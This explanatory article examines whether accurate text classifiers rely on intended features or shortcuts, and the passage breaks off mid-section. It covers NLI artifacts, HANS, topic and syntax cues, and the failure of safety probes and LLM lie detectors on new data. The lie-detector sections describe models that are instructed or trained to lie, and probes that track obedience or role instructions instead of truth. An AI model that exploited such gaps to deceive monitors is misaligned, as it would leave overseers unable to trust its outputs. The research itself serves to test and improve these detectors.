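# Whether accurate language-model classifiers use genuine class features or spurious correlations, and how to test it

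## How a text classifier can be right for the wrong reason

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes. It may sort film reviews into positive and negative, emails into spam and legitimate mail, or chatbot requests into harmful and harmless. Many classifiers now start from a language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict words. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of texts it puts in the right class.

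High accuracy doesn't show how a classifier reaches its answers. It may use a feature that defines the class, such as the opinion a reviewer expresses, or one that only correlates with the class in the available data, such as the reviewer's punctuation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, points out that two models can behave identically while one relies on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts. Researchers disagree about how often accurate classifiers rely on shortcuts, how to find out, and whether the distinction between robust features and shortcuts is always real.

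### From language model to classifier

Developers turn a language model into a classifier by fine-tuning it, training a probe on its activations, or prompting it. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used all three methods to recognise conversations in which a chatbot's answer could lead to significant harm.

Fine-tuning means further training a pretrained model's weights on a particular task. A language model normally ends in a layer that scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. McKenzie and colleagues replaced that layer with a small one that outputs a score for the class, then trained the whole network on labelled conversations.

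A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes a language model's activations as input and leaves the model unchanged. The activations are the numbers that each layer of the network produces for every token of the text. McKenzie and colleagues used the activations from layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. Their simplest probes average the activations over the text, take a weighted sum and convert the result to a number between 0 and 1.

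Prompting needs no training. The developer describes the classes in words, and the model chooses one. In this case the team gave the model each conversation with two possible continuations, one rating it high-stakes and the other low-stakes, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to them. The probes did about as well as medium-sized fine-tuned or prompted models while using roughly a millionth of the computation, and the largest prompted models were among the best overall. The ranking varies with the task. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), prompted models match or beat a fine-tuned one on sentiment, but most of them do worse than it on genre and topic, where the labels follow detailed guidelines.

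Fine-tuned models and probes learn from labelled examples, so they can pick up any regularity in those examples, including unwanted ones. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write their training conversations, and particular words in the first attempts gave away the class. They changed the procedure, then used a classifier that uses only which words occur, not their order, to find and discard texts dominated by giveaways such as "minor" or "trivial". A model prompted without examples avoids this problem, though it keeps whatever it learned in pretraining, and a model prompted with labelled examples can again pick up unwanted patterns from them. The computer scientist He He (2022), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP*, reports experiments in which GPT-3 followed spurious patterns that the experimenters had planted in the prompt, though less so when the labels were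 words like "Positive" instead of digits.

### What a held-out test measures

Developers usually measure accuracy by splitting their labelled texts at random into a training set and a test set. A classifier that has only memorised its training texts will fail on the test set. But a random split also gives both sets the same spurious correlations, because their texts come from the same source. If satisfied customers on a review site tend to use exclamation marks, a classifier that treats exclamation marks as a sign of a positive review will do well on both sets.

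*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem using nested sets of decision rules. Some of all possible rules solve the training data, some of those also solve a test set from the same source, and only some of these still work on data that differ systematically from the training data. A shortcut is a rule that works on the ordinary test set but fails on the systematically different data. The paper's toy example uses pictures of stars and moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. Shape, the number of white pixels and position each distinguish the two classes, so more pictures from the same source can't show which rule a network follows. The network trained on these pictures used position, and its performance fell to chance when position no longer indicated the class. People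 expect shape to be the relevant feature, but nothing in the training data favored it over position.

### Three meanings of "feature"

Researchers use "feature" to mean at least three things. It can mean a property of the text, such as whether a review recommends the film, is sarcastic or ends in an exclamation mark. It can mean a token in the input, such as "awesome" or the exclamation mark itself. It can also mean something inside the model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists the candidates: single neurons, directions in the space of activations, the elements of a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites activations as many rarely active components), and the nodes of a circuit (a subnetwork that explains some behaviour). Barez and colleagues require an internal feature's activation both to predict the presence of a concept and to influence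 what the model does.

A review can be plainly negative without containing a negative word, as in "I wanted to give up in the first hour", one of He He's sample reviews. A neuron in the model may also be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. So if a direction becomes active on positive reviews, we still don't know which property of the reviews it tracks. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* similarly argues that a probe's 95% accuracy on sentiment does not show that it has found "the sentiment direction", because many directions may do about equally well and the probe may rely on something that is only correlated with sentiment.

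An intended feature is the property of a text that the designers want the classifier to use, here the reviewer's opinion. A cue is any property of the text that predicts the label, whether intended or spurious.

### The exclamation mark

He He gives an example training set of six film reviews. The three positive reviews end in an exclamation mark and the three negative ones do not, so "positive if it ends in an exclamation mark" and "positive if it recommends the film" fit the data equally well. The two rules give different labels only for reviews such as "Complete waste of two hours of my time!"

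In a larger hypothetical collection with exceptions to the pattern, 950 of 1,000 positive reviews and 50 of 1,000 negative reviews end in an exclamation mark. The table compares a rule that uses only the exclamation mark with a classifier that classifies reviews by the opinion they express and gets one in twenty wrong, regardless of punctuation.

| Group | Reviews | Accuracy, mark only | Accuracy, opinion |
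|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, with mark | 950 | 100% | 95% |
| Positive, without mark | 50 | 0% | 95% |
| Negative, with mark | 50 | 0% | 95% |
| Negative, without mark | 950 | 100% | 95% |
| All reviews | 2,000 | 95% | 95% |

The mark's association with the label is a spurious correlation because it holds in these data but is not what the task is about. A rule that relies on this correlation and works on the usual test set is a shortcut.

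Neither term describes any particular trained model, whereas reliance does. A model relies on a cue if its output depends on that cue. For example, it relies on the mark if adding one to a negative review pushes the prediction towards positive. The classifier in the last column does not rely on the mark, although it may have learned from exactly the same reviews. *UNMASK* (2026) presents an automated search for shortcuts, meant to close the gap between finding a correlation in the dataset and establishing that a model exploits it. On one dataset, its tests confirmed nine of ten candidate cues in one language model and six in another, so a count of correlations in the data would have overstated how many cues each model relied on.

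The difference does not appear in the bottom row of the table because overall accuracy averages the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the texts. For the shortcut, this gives 0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 0% = 95%, where 0.95 is the share of reviews in which the exclamation mark and the opinion agree. That share depends on the site the reviews come from. On a site where people use exclamation marks regardless of their opinion, it drops to one half, and the shortcut's accuracy falls to 50%, no better than random guessing.

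A classifier may also use both cues. Suppose it is 99% accurate on reviews where the punctuation mark and the opinion agree, and 60% accurate where they disagree. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 97%. On the usual test, it would score higher than either column of the table, but it would still misjudge 40% of the reviews where the mark and the opinion disagree.

Worst-group accuracy can reveal such failures. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) form one group for every combination of a label and a value of the suspected cue, then look at the group with the lowest accuracy. In the table, the lowest group accuracy is 0% for the shortcut and 95% for the classifier that judges opinion. Real gaps are smaller but can still be large. A fine-tuned BERT, an early Google language model, averaged 82.5% accuracy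 on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another) but only 65.7% in its worst group. Training accuracy did not reveal this gap, because it was 99.9% even in the worst group. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) attributes such gaps to the training objective, because minimising the average error gives the large groups most of the influence.

The measure has two limits. Researchers must already suspect a cue before they can form the groups. A low figure also does not by itself prove that the classifier relies on the cue, since the texts in a small group may be harder to classify.

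### Clever Hans and the husky

The worry is older than computers. In the early twentieth century Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited a horse named Hans that tapped out the answers to sums with its hoof. A commission led by the psychologist Carl Stumpf concluded in 1904 that no tricks were involved. Stumpf's assistant Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans with other questioners, with blinders on, and with questioners who did not know the answer.

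Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers, was right 50 times out of 56 when it could see the questioner and twice out of 35 when it could not. The questioner also had to know the answer. In 1907 Pfungst showed that Hans was reacting to small involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face as the taps approached the right number. Testing Hans on new sums under the old conditions would not have revealed this, however many were used. Pfungst discovered it by separating the cue from the correct answer. He never managed the converse test of making Hans answer wrongly by giving it false signals.

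In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, eight right and two wrong, to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible basis for its predictions. After the students saw which region of each picture had influenced the prediction, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Because the researchers made the classifier flawed on purpose, the result is evidence about people's ability to recognise a shortcut once a method highlights it, but not about how often shortcuts arise unplanned.

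The highlighting came from an attribution method, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction. A simple version for text deletes one token at a time and measures how much the prediction changes. For example, a sentiment classifier might give "this is awesome!", a sentence from *The Reliability Paradox* (2024), a 96% probability of being positive, with 93% when "awesome" is deleted and 55% when the exclamation mark is deleted (these numbers are invented). The exclamation mark then scores 41 points and "awesome" scores 3, which suggests that the classifier relies on punctuation, a poor guide to sentiment in other text. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, deletes many random combinations of words, fits a linear formula to the classifier's predictions, and uses the coefficients as scores. Other methods use the network's gradients or score its internal parts,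 and Barez and colleagues warn that different methods can explain the same prediction quite differently.

Ribeiro and colleagues also found a spurious correlation in text that nobody had planted. A classifier based on single words, not a language model, sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it used words such as "Posting", which is part of the message header. That word occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were labelled atheism. On a balanced set of web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%. A second version, trained after many such words were removed, scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing by held-out accuracy would have selected the version that generalized worse.

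Similar cases occur with current language models. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven language models to recognise malicious prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on test data from the same sources as the training data. On two collections from other sources, containing only harmful prompts, they caught at most 43%, and in several cases under 1%.

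A drop like that shows that something failed to carry over, but not what. To find out, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts malicious. When GPT-4o then rephrased the same harmless content, the probes classified 83% to 100% of it correctly. This suggests that they were relying on phrasing, though a rewrite may change more than phrasing. They also gave false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process. However, probes that McKenzie and colleagues trained on texts without the giveaway words performed well on datasets from other sources.

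Researchers draw three different conclusions from cases like these. Some think that training on ordinary data produces shortcuts so often that a high score on a matching test set is weak evidence that a classifier uses the intended feature. Others think that high scores mostly come from learning the task, especially since, as He He observes, pretraining and larger models have consistently made classifiers more robust. A third group thinks that no cue is genuine or spurious in itself, and that whether a classifier is right for the wrong reason depends on what people intend to use it for.

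## The case that high scores often rest on shortcuts

Researchers who distrust high scores start from how a classifier learns. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower a loss, usually the average of −log p over the training texts, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. This loss depends only on p, so a review with p = 0.95 contributes the same amount whether the model relied on the opinion in it or on an exclamation mark.

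Training can even favour a classifier that relies on exclamation marks. In the film-review example, the classifier that used both opinion and punctuation scored higher than the one that used opinion alone. The same can happen whenever a model detects the intended feature imperfectly and a spurious cue provides further information about the label. How much a model relies on the cue also depends on how easy the cue is to learn.

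On this view a high score is weak evidence in a precise sense. Evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities that each gives to it:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(score if the model uses the intended feature) / P(score if it uses a shortcut)

If a model that uses genuine features and one that uses shortcuts would both score 95%, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the score doesn't change the odds between them. It only rules out models that have learned nothing useful. This argument works only where the data contain a spurious cue strong enough to produce the score, so its defenders have to show that ordinary datasets contain such cues and that trained models rely on them.

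Geirhos and colleagues stated the argument in general form in 2020. They argue that shortcuts arise because datasets offer them and because models learn any feature that separates the classes, even if it isn't what defines them. More data doesn't solve this, they argue, because very large datasets have systematic biases too. Deleting one cue may not solve it either. They cite a hiring tool at Amazon that learned from past decisions to favour men, and that could still infer gender from the names of women's colleges when applicants' names were missing. They advise crediting a model with an ability only if a shortcut can't adequately explain its results, a rule they adapted from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's 1903 principle for interpreting animal behaviour. The argument doesn't establish how often shortcuts occur, and most of the paper's examples involve images.

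### Classifying with half the input

The foundational evidence for text classifiers comes from natural language inference. Each item pairs a premise with a second sentence, the hypothesis, and the label is entailment, contradiction or neutral. For SNLI, a Stanford dataset of about 550,000 pairs, crowd workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. One premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. A worker wrote that there are at least three people on a loading dock (entailment), that the woman is selling the sticks to provide for her family (neutral), and that she is not taking money for them (contradiction).

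Since the label describes a relation between two sentences, a classifier that receives only one of them, the hypothesis, should do little better than always guessing the most common label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, 2018) trained such a classifier with fastText, a simple program that uses only words and pairs of adjacent words. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources, it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the same guessing strategy.

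The cues came from the workers' habits. The team found the cue words by calculating log [p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label))] for every word and label. This quantity is zero when the word and the label are independent, and it grows as they occur together more often than chance predicts. "Nobody" and "never" marked contradictions, "because" and "tall" marked neutral sentences, and "animal" and "outdoors" marked entailed ones. The instructions may have suggested some of these words, since their sample premise was about two dogs running through a field and the sample entailed sentence was "There are animals outdoors." Length was also a cue, since half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens were neutral.

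Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same check on ten datasets with a neural network. It beat guessing on six and did no better on the other four, so such cues are common but not universal. The largest gains came on SNLI (69.0%) and MultiNLI, where people had written the hypotheses specifically for the dataset. But on one dataset that researchers had converted automatically from another task, the network reached 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%. Some of the success may be legitimate, because general knowledge can show that a hypothesis is implausible whatever the premise.

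A hypothesis-only score shows that the data contain a cue, but, as defenders of high scores reply, a model that receives both sentences need not use it. Showing that it does requires a test of reliance, such as the one in *UNMASK*. Gururangan and colleagues took a step towards such a test by dividing each test set into the examples their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly (the easy part) and the rest (the hard part). The best of three full models scored 86.5% on all of SNLI, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues.

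The gap is better evidence of partial reliance than of total reliance on cues in the hypothesis. A model that used only those cues should have done badly on the hard part, where they had led the simpler classifier to wrong answers, but this model scored more than twice what guessing among three labels would give. Some hard pairs may also be ambiguous, or difficult for reasons unrelated to the cues.

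Researchers still use the method. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) builds its hypothesis-only classifier from ELECTRA, a pretrained language model. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) applies the same idea to a widely used collection of fake and real news, using a classifier that receives only metadata. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) again reports length as a shortcut, this time in fake-news and sarcasm detection across three languages, including Urdu.

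### A test set that a word-overlap rule fails

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) moved from cues in the data to the behaviour of trained models, which they suspected of predicting entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise. The MultiNLI training set contains 2,158 pairs that support this rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right 89% of the time when it applies. The 261 exceptions are fewer than one in a thousand of the 392,702 training pairs, so a model that gets them all wrong loses almost no accuracy. Over half of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get those right by adding a second shortcut about negation and keeping the first.

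The team built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to find out whether models follow the rule. It covers the overlap rule and two narrower versions of it. For each of the three, the table gives a sentence pair where the rule wrongly predicts entailment.

| The rule predicts entailment if the hypothesis is | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| made up of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
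| an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

In the first row, every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, so a rule that checks only for shared words predicts entailment. This is wrong, because in the premise the actor paid the doctor. The rule would also predict entailment for "The actor paid the doctor", which would be correct, but no rule that ignores word order can distinguish the two hypotheses.

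For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They filled each template with different nouns and verbs to produce 1,000 pairs, or 30,000 in all. A model that follows the rules would score 100% on half of HANS and 0% on the other half. The team chose nouns that could plausibly be the subject or object of the verbs, so that a model couldn't use plausibility to find the answer. They used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the MultiNLI training set in each construction the test needs.

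Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, came close to this pattern. They labelled nearly all the entailed pairs correctly, but most of their scores on the non-entailed pairs were below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT did better than the rest on two of the three rules but stayed far below chance. It scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", but 39% when the premise joined two nouns with "and", so it did not always apply the overlap rule. Crowd workers scored 75% on the entailed pairs and 77% on the non-entailed ones, so difficulty doesn't explain the models' lopsided errors.

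BERT's errors on HANS don't seem to come from a lack of grammatical knowledge. As McCoy and colleagues note, earlier tests suggested that BERT can distinguish subjects from objects. They added 30,000 HANS-style pairs to the training data, an increase of about 8%, and the retrained BERT did very well on HANS. Its accuracy on MultiNLI barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%. The two versions therefore scored almost the same on the ordinary test, although the original treated overlapping words as a sign of entailment and the retrained one mostly did not.

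The repair was incomplete. When the team left some kinds of sentence out of the additional training data, BERT handled some of those kinds well and others badly. It scored 0% on pairs where a passive premise entails the hypothesis when the additional data included no such pairs. It had probably learned a new shortcut from the remaining passive examples, that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis.

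### Topics as shortcuts

A cue can also be a topic that reviewers express in many different words. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of training reviews in which most mentions of food are positive. A model trained on them may classify a complaint about an overdressed Thai steak as positive, even if no training review mentions Thai steak.

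They measure such a shortcut by comparing texts with the same label. For a two-class task, they take the accuracy on positive texts with the concept minus the accuracy on positive texts without it, then subtract the same difference for negative texts. Suppose a classifier is right about 96% of positive reviews that mention music, 84% of negative reviews that mention music, and 90% of reviews of either kind that don't. The bias is (96 − 90) − (84 − 90) = 12 points. If positive and negative reviews are equally common, the classifier's accuracy is 90% with or without music, so a comparison of overall accuracies would not show the bias.

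The team fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, on four collections of reviews and tested three concepts in each. They found strong topic shortcuts for only two of the twelve concepts, music in film reviews and style in shoe reviews, where the bias was about 12 points. The bias was below 4 points for the other ten concepts, and below 1 point for four of those.

Shortcuts became much more common when the training data encouraged them. Zhou and colleagues changed the training sets so that every review mentioning a given concept had the same label. In one set of restaurant reviews, the bias for food then rose from about 1 point to 15 and the bias for service from less than 1 to 13, though the bias for music fell from 12 to 8. A single bias figure could arise because reviews that mention a topic are harder to classify. This comparison is stronger evidence of reliance on shortcuts because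 the test reviews stayed the same and only the training data changed.

Individual words explain only part of this bias. Masking the ten words most closely associated with music reduced it only from 12 points to 8, while adding artificial reviews to balance the labels reduced it to 4. Putting a skewed set of eight examples in the prompt had a smaller effect on GPT-3.5. For food in the restaurant reviews, the bias rose from 0.7 points with balanced examples to 3.2 with skewed ones.

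### Sentence patterns that stand in for subject areas

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) looked for a grammatical shortcut in larger models, including some that had been instruction-tuned, or trained further to follow users' requests. They suspected that models learn to associate a syntactic template (a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb) with a subject area, or domain, and answer accordingly. One of the models they trained answered "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless string with the same template.

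The first experiment tested fact completion rather than classification, but it gave the team full control over the cue. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 sentences built from facts in Wikipedia. The facts covered four domains (locations, people, organisations and creative works), and each domain had one template of its own. The templates deliberately linked a subject to an object without naming the relation between them.

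The test sentences came in five variants. Four keep the template, and the fifth, the paraphrase, changes it. Each variant has an in-domain version, which puts a fact in a template from its own domain, and a cross-domain version, which puts it in a template from another domain. For example, a cross-domain sentence might link a city to its country with a template used in training only for the genres of creative works. The table shows how often the instruction-tuned 13-billion-parameter model answered correctly.

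| Variant | Example wording between subject and object | In-domain | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (wording from training) | "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent (random words, same parts of speech) | "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" | 0.13 | 0.24 |
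| Paraphrase (same meaning, new template) | the subject and object move to the end of the sentence | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Memorised facts alone can't easily explain the fall from 0.94 to 0.40, because a model that had only memorised which country goes with which city would answer correctly in either template. The drop also didn't consistently shrink as models got larger. On the exact wording, it was 0.51 for the smallest instruction-tuned model, 0.41 for the middle one and 0.54 for the largest.

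It is less clear whether grammar is the cue. The model got only 13% of the disfluent sentences right in-domain, even though they have the same sequence of parts of speech as the training sentences, so the template was not enough without recognisable wording. The antonym example from Shaib and colleagues does not clearly reverse the meaning, because to "lack a detachment" is close to having an association. This weakens their reading of the high antonym score as a sign that syntax can override meaning.

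Using one template per domain also limits what the experiment shows. Template and domain were perfectly correlated in training, so the model saw no examples that separated them. Because the wording was vague, the template was also the main clue, apart from the subject itself, to which fact the model should supply. A model that used it was arguably doing the task as the training data defined it. The experiment shows how readily a model picks up such a cue when the data contain no exceptions, but models trained on more varied sentences might rely on it much less.

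The second experiment used real training data. OLMo-2-7B had trained on FlanV2, a collection of tasks that pairs each dataset with a fixed set of prompt templates. One of the datasets is Sentiment140, in which the model labels short messages as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers didn't know which messages had appeared with which templates, so they inferred it from the model's answers. If the model labelled a message correctly with a template's exact wording, they counted the combination as in-domain, and otherwise as cross-domain. After they replaced words in the templates with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B got 85% of the in-domain combinations right and 48% of the cross-domain ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 69% and 36%.

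Sorting the combinations this way produces some of the gap by itself. The in-domain group contains only combinations the model had just answered correctly, and the cross-domain group only those it had just got wrong. Changing a few words usually leaves an answer the same, so the first group would score higher even if the model associated no template with any subject area. The results on the other variants aren't clear evidence that the model relies on syntax either. By the paper's criteria, reliance on syntax should also produce high in-domain scores on antonym and disfluent prompts, but OLMo-2-7B scored 46% and 15% on these, which is closer to the pattern the paper gives for reliance on particular words. Shaib and colleagues also caution that they can't confirm whether GPT-4o was trained on FlanV2, and they did not test reasoning models.

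### Safety probes on new data

Probes for harmful or deceptive text are a practical test of the argument because developers want to use them on inputs that differ from the training set. Wang and colleagues, whose near-perfect probes missed most harmful prompts from other sources, also ran a check much like the hypothesis-only baseline. On the same data, they trained naive Bayes classifiers, which count words and short word sequences without using a language model. These classifiers scored between 84% and 100% on the matching test sets, mostly above 95%, so surface cues in the datasets were enough to produce a high score.

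The size of the collapse partly reflects how Wang and colleagues measured it, using new datasets that each contained only one class. The probes were right 79% to 95% of the time on the harmless dataset, so they tended to classify unfamiliar text as harmless. A badly placed threshold could account for part of that tendency.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 18 datasets of prompts and trained probes on a language model's activations to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones. Fomin measured performance by AUC, which is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen malicious prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It doesn't depend on a threshold, and 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the AUC was 0.996. When Fomin left one whole dataset at a time out of training and tested on it, the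 AUC was 0.912. That is still far above chance, but the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. On three other language models, the AUC fell by between 0.08 and 0.165.

Eleven of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe could often take a shortcut by inferring a prompt's label from its source. A separate classifier identified the source from the model's internal features 96.6% of the time. Single-class datasets can't fully explain the gap, though, because it persisted on datasets that contained both classes.

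A classifier's performance can drop on new data for reasons other than shortcuts. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that deception comes in several kinds. The best single probe raised the AUC by only 0.032, whereas choosing the best probe for each kind afterwards raised it by 0.108. A probe may therefore fail on a new dataset because it learned to recognise a different kind of deception. The labels may also be wrong. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) presents evidence that some models trained to lie for tests of lie detectors may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about.

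von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, addressed this uncertainty by constructing tests that set truth against a suspected cue. They first had language models answer factual questions either as a normal assistant or in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. They kept only questions that the normal assistant answered correctly. Most lie-detection probes from earlier work separated the true answers from the false ones well, with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every false answer followed an instruction to play a role and no true answer did, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. The team then put both kinds of answer after the same role instruction. Two probes dropped below chance, from 0.90 to 0.33 and from 0.86 to 0.44, while two others hardly changed.

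One suspected cue was obedience. Models are normally trained to be honest, so a false answer usually goes against what the model is supposed to do. To separate truth from obedience, the team asked questions such as "What is 7+6?" and required the answer in square brackets. The correct answer broke this rule and the wrong one followed it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5, several of them below 0.1, so they ranked false answers that followed the rule above true answers that broke it. The exception had ranked answers backwards in other tests.

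The team then trained a new probe on simple facts, adding questions that the model was instructed to answer falsely, so that obedient answers in the training data were no longer always true. The new probe scored 0.976 when true and false answers followed the same role instruction, and 1.0 on the obedience test. As with HANS, the model's activations contained the information, but the original training data had not led the probes to use it. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Using labels from new datasets, a search found 8 to 15 directions in a model's activations. A probe using only these directions and trained only on the original data did nearly as well as one trained on the new data. Simpler ways of ranking the directions failed to find them.

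Correcting for known cues does not guarantee that a probe detects the intended feature. Von Klinski and colleagues tested a probe from Cooney and colleagues that uses a model's activations as it answers a follow-up question about whether it has just lied. On Google's Gemma 4, this probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and on two similar tests for other suspected cues. But when true and false answers followed the same role instruction, its AUC was 0.171, meaning it usually ranked true and false answers in the wrong order. The researchers infer that the probe probably relies on another cue they have not identified.

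## The case that high scores mostly reflect the task

Researchers who give high scores more credit can accept that a score alone doesn't show whether a model uses the intended feature or a shortcut. They argue that the model was likely to learn the intended feature. A model may not rely on a cue that allows a shortcut, and one that does may have learned the intended feature too, like the film-review classifier that combined opinion with punctuation. Pretraining also gives a model knowledge of language that makes the intended feature easier to learn than from the labelled texts alone.

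### Rewriting the premise

Hypothesis-only classifiers show that a model could do well on natural language inference without reading the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, asked whether models given both sentences ignore the premise. They compared such a model to a person learning a task from examples that allow cheating. The person has to cheat if they never see the premise, but may still learn the task properly if they do.

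RoBERTa-base, which has BERT's design but much more pretraining, scored 70% on SNLI when fine-tuned on only the hypothesis and 91% when fine-tuned on both sentences. In δ-SNLI, the task is to decide whether a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. For example, "He is browsing a menu" makes it less likely that a man in a restaurant is eating. RoBERTa-base scored 65% on this task when fine-tuned on only the new sentence and 82% when fine-tuned on the full input.

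These gains don't show what the full model does when the hypothesis alone gives away the answer. To test this, Srikanth and Rudinger picked test examples that the partial-input model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, since these were most likely to contain cues. They rewrote the context to change the correct label but kept the sentence with the suspected cue unchanged. In one SNLI pair, the original premise describes a girl walking an ox through a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding her ox in a desert. In the new premise, she sits on an ox in the middle of the Sahara, which entails the hypothesis.

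One author edited 600 examples, half from each dataset, and the other labelled them without seeing the intended answers. Their agreement was substantial (0.78 and 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer after the edit, so it would be wrong wherever it had been right before. The table shows how often the full RoBERTa model gave the new correct label on SNLI, with 50 examples for each change.

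| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

On δ-SNLI, the model was correct about 75% of the time in both directions. A word-counting model that received the full edited examples scored only 16% on SNLI and 24% on δ-SNLI, so the edits had not simply introduced new giveaway words.

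RoBERTa clearly used the premise, though imperfectly. Its accuracy in the table averages 73%, compared with 91% on the ordinary test. When a neutral pair became an entailed one, it scored 42%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. The paper's statement that accuracy was consistently above 70% is wrong for these pairs. The paper's more careful main conclusion is that a high partial-input score is a warning that a full model might ignore the context, but doesn't prove that it does.

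Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated this kind of test to run it on more models and datasets. They replaced each premise with a random one from the same dataset. The new premise is unrelated to the hypothesis, so the correct label is nearly always neutral, as it was in all 50 MultiNLI pairs they checked by hand. For pairs that a model had originally labelled entailment or contradiction, they counted how often its answer changed.

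The results depended on the dataset. Models fine-tuned on RTE, a smaller inference dataset, changed their answers 97% to 100% of the time. Models fine-tuned on MultiNLI changed their answers only 47% to 82% of the time, so they often kept an answer that the new premise could not support. In reading comprehension, partial-input models beat the simplest baseline by 32 to 71 points, yet the full models changed their answers more than 95% of the time. The strength of a cue in the data therefore did not reliably predict whether models relied on it.

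Training can also correct a model's failure to use the premise. When Elazar and colleagues added pairs with random premises to the MultiNLI training data, T5-large's share of changed answers rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. But a model can pass this test and still use the word-overlap rule, because a random premise shares few words with the hypothesis.

### Refitting the last layer

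A model that relies on a cue may still have learned the intended feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this possibility by separating what a network represents from how its final layer uses it. For each class k, the final layer calculates

score for class k = wₖ · e(x) + bₖ

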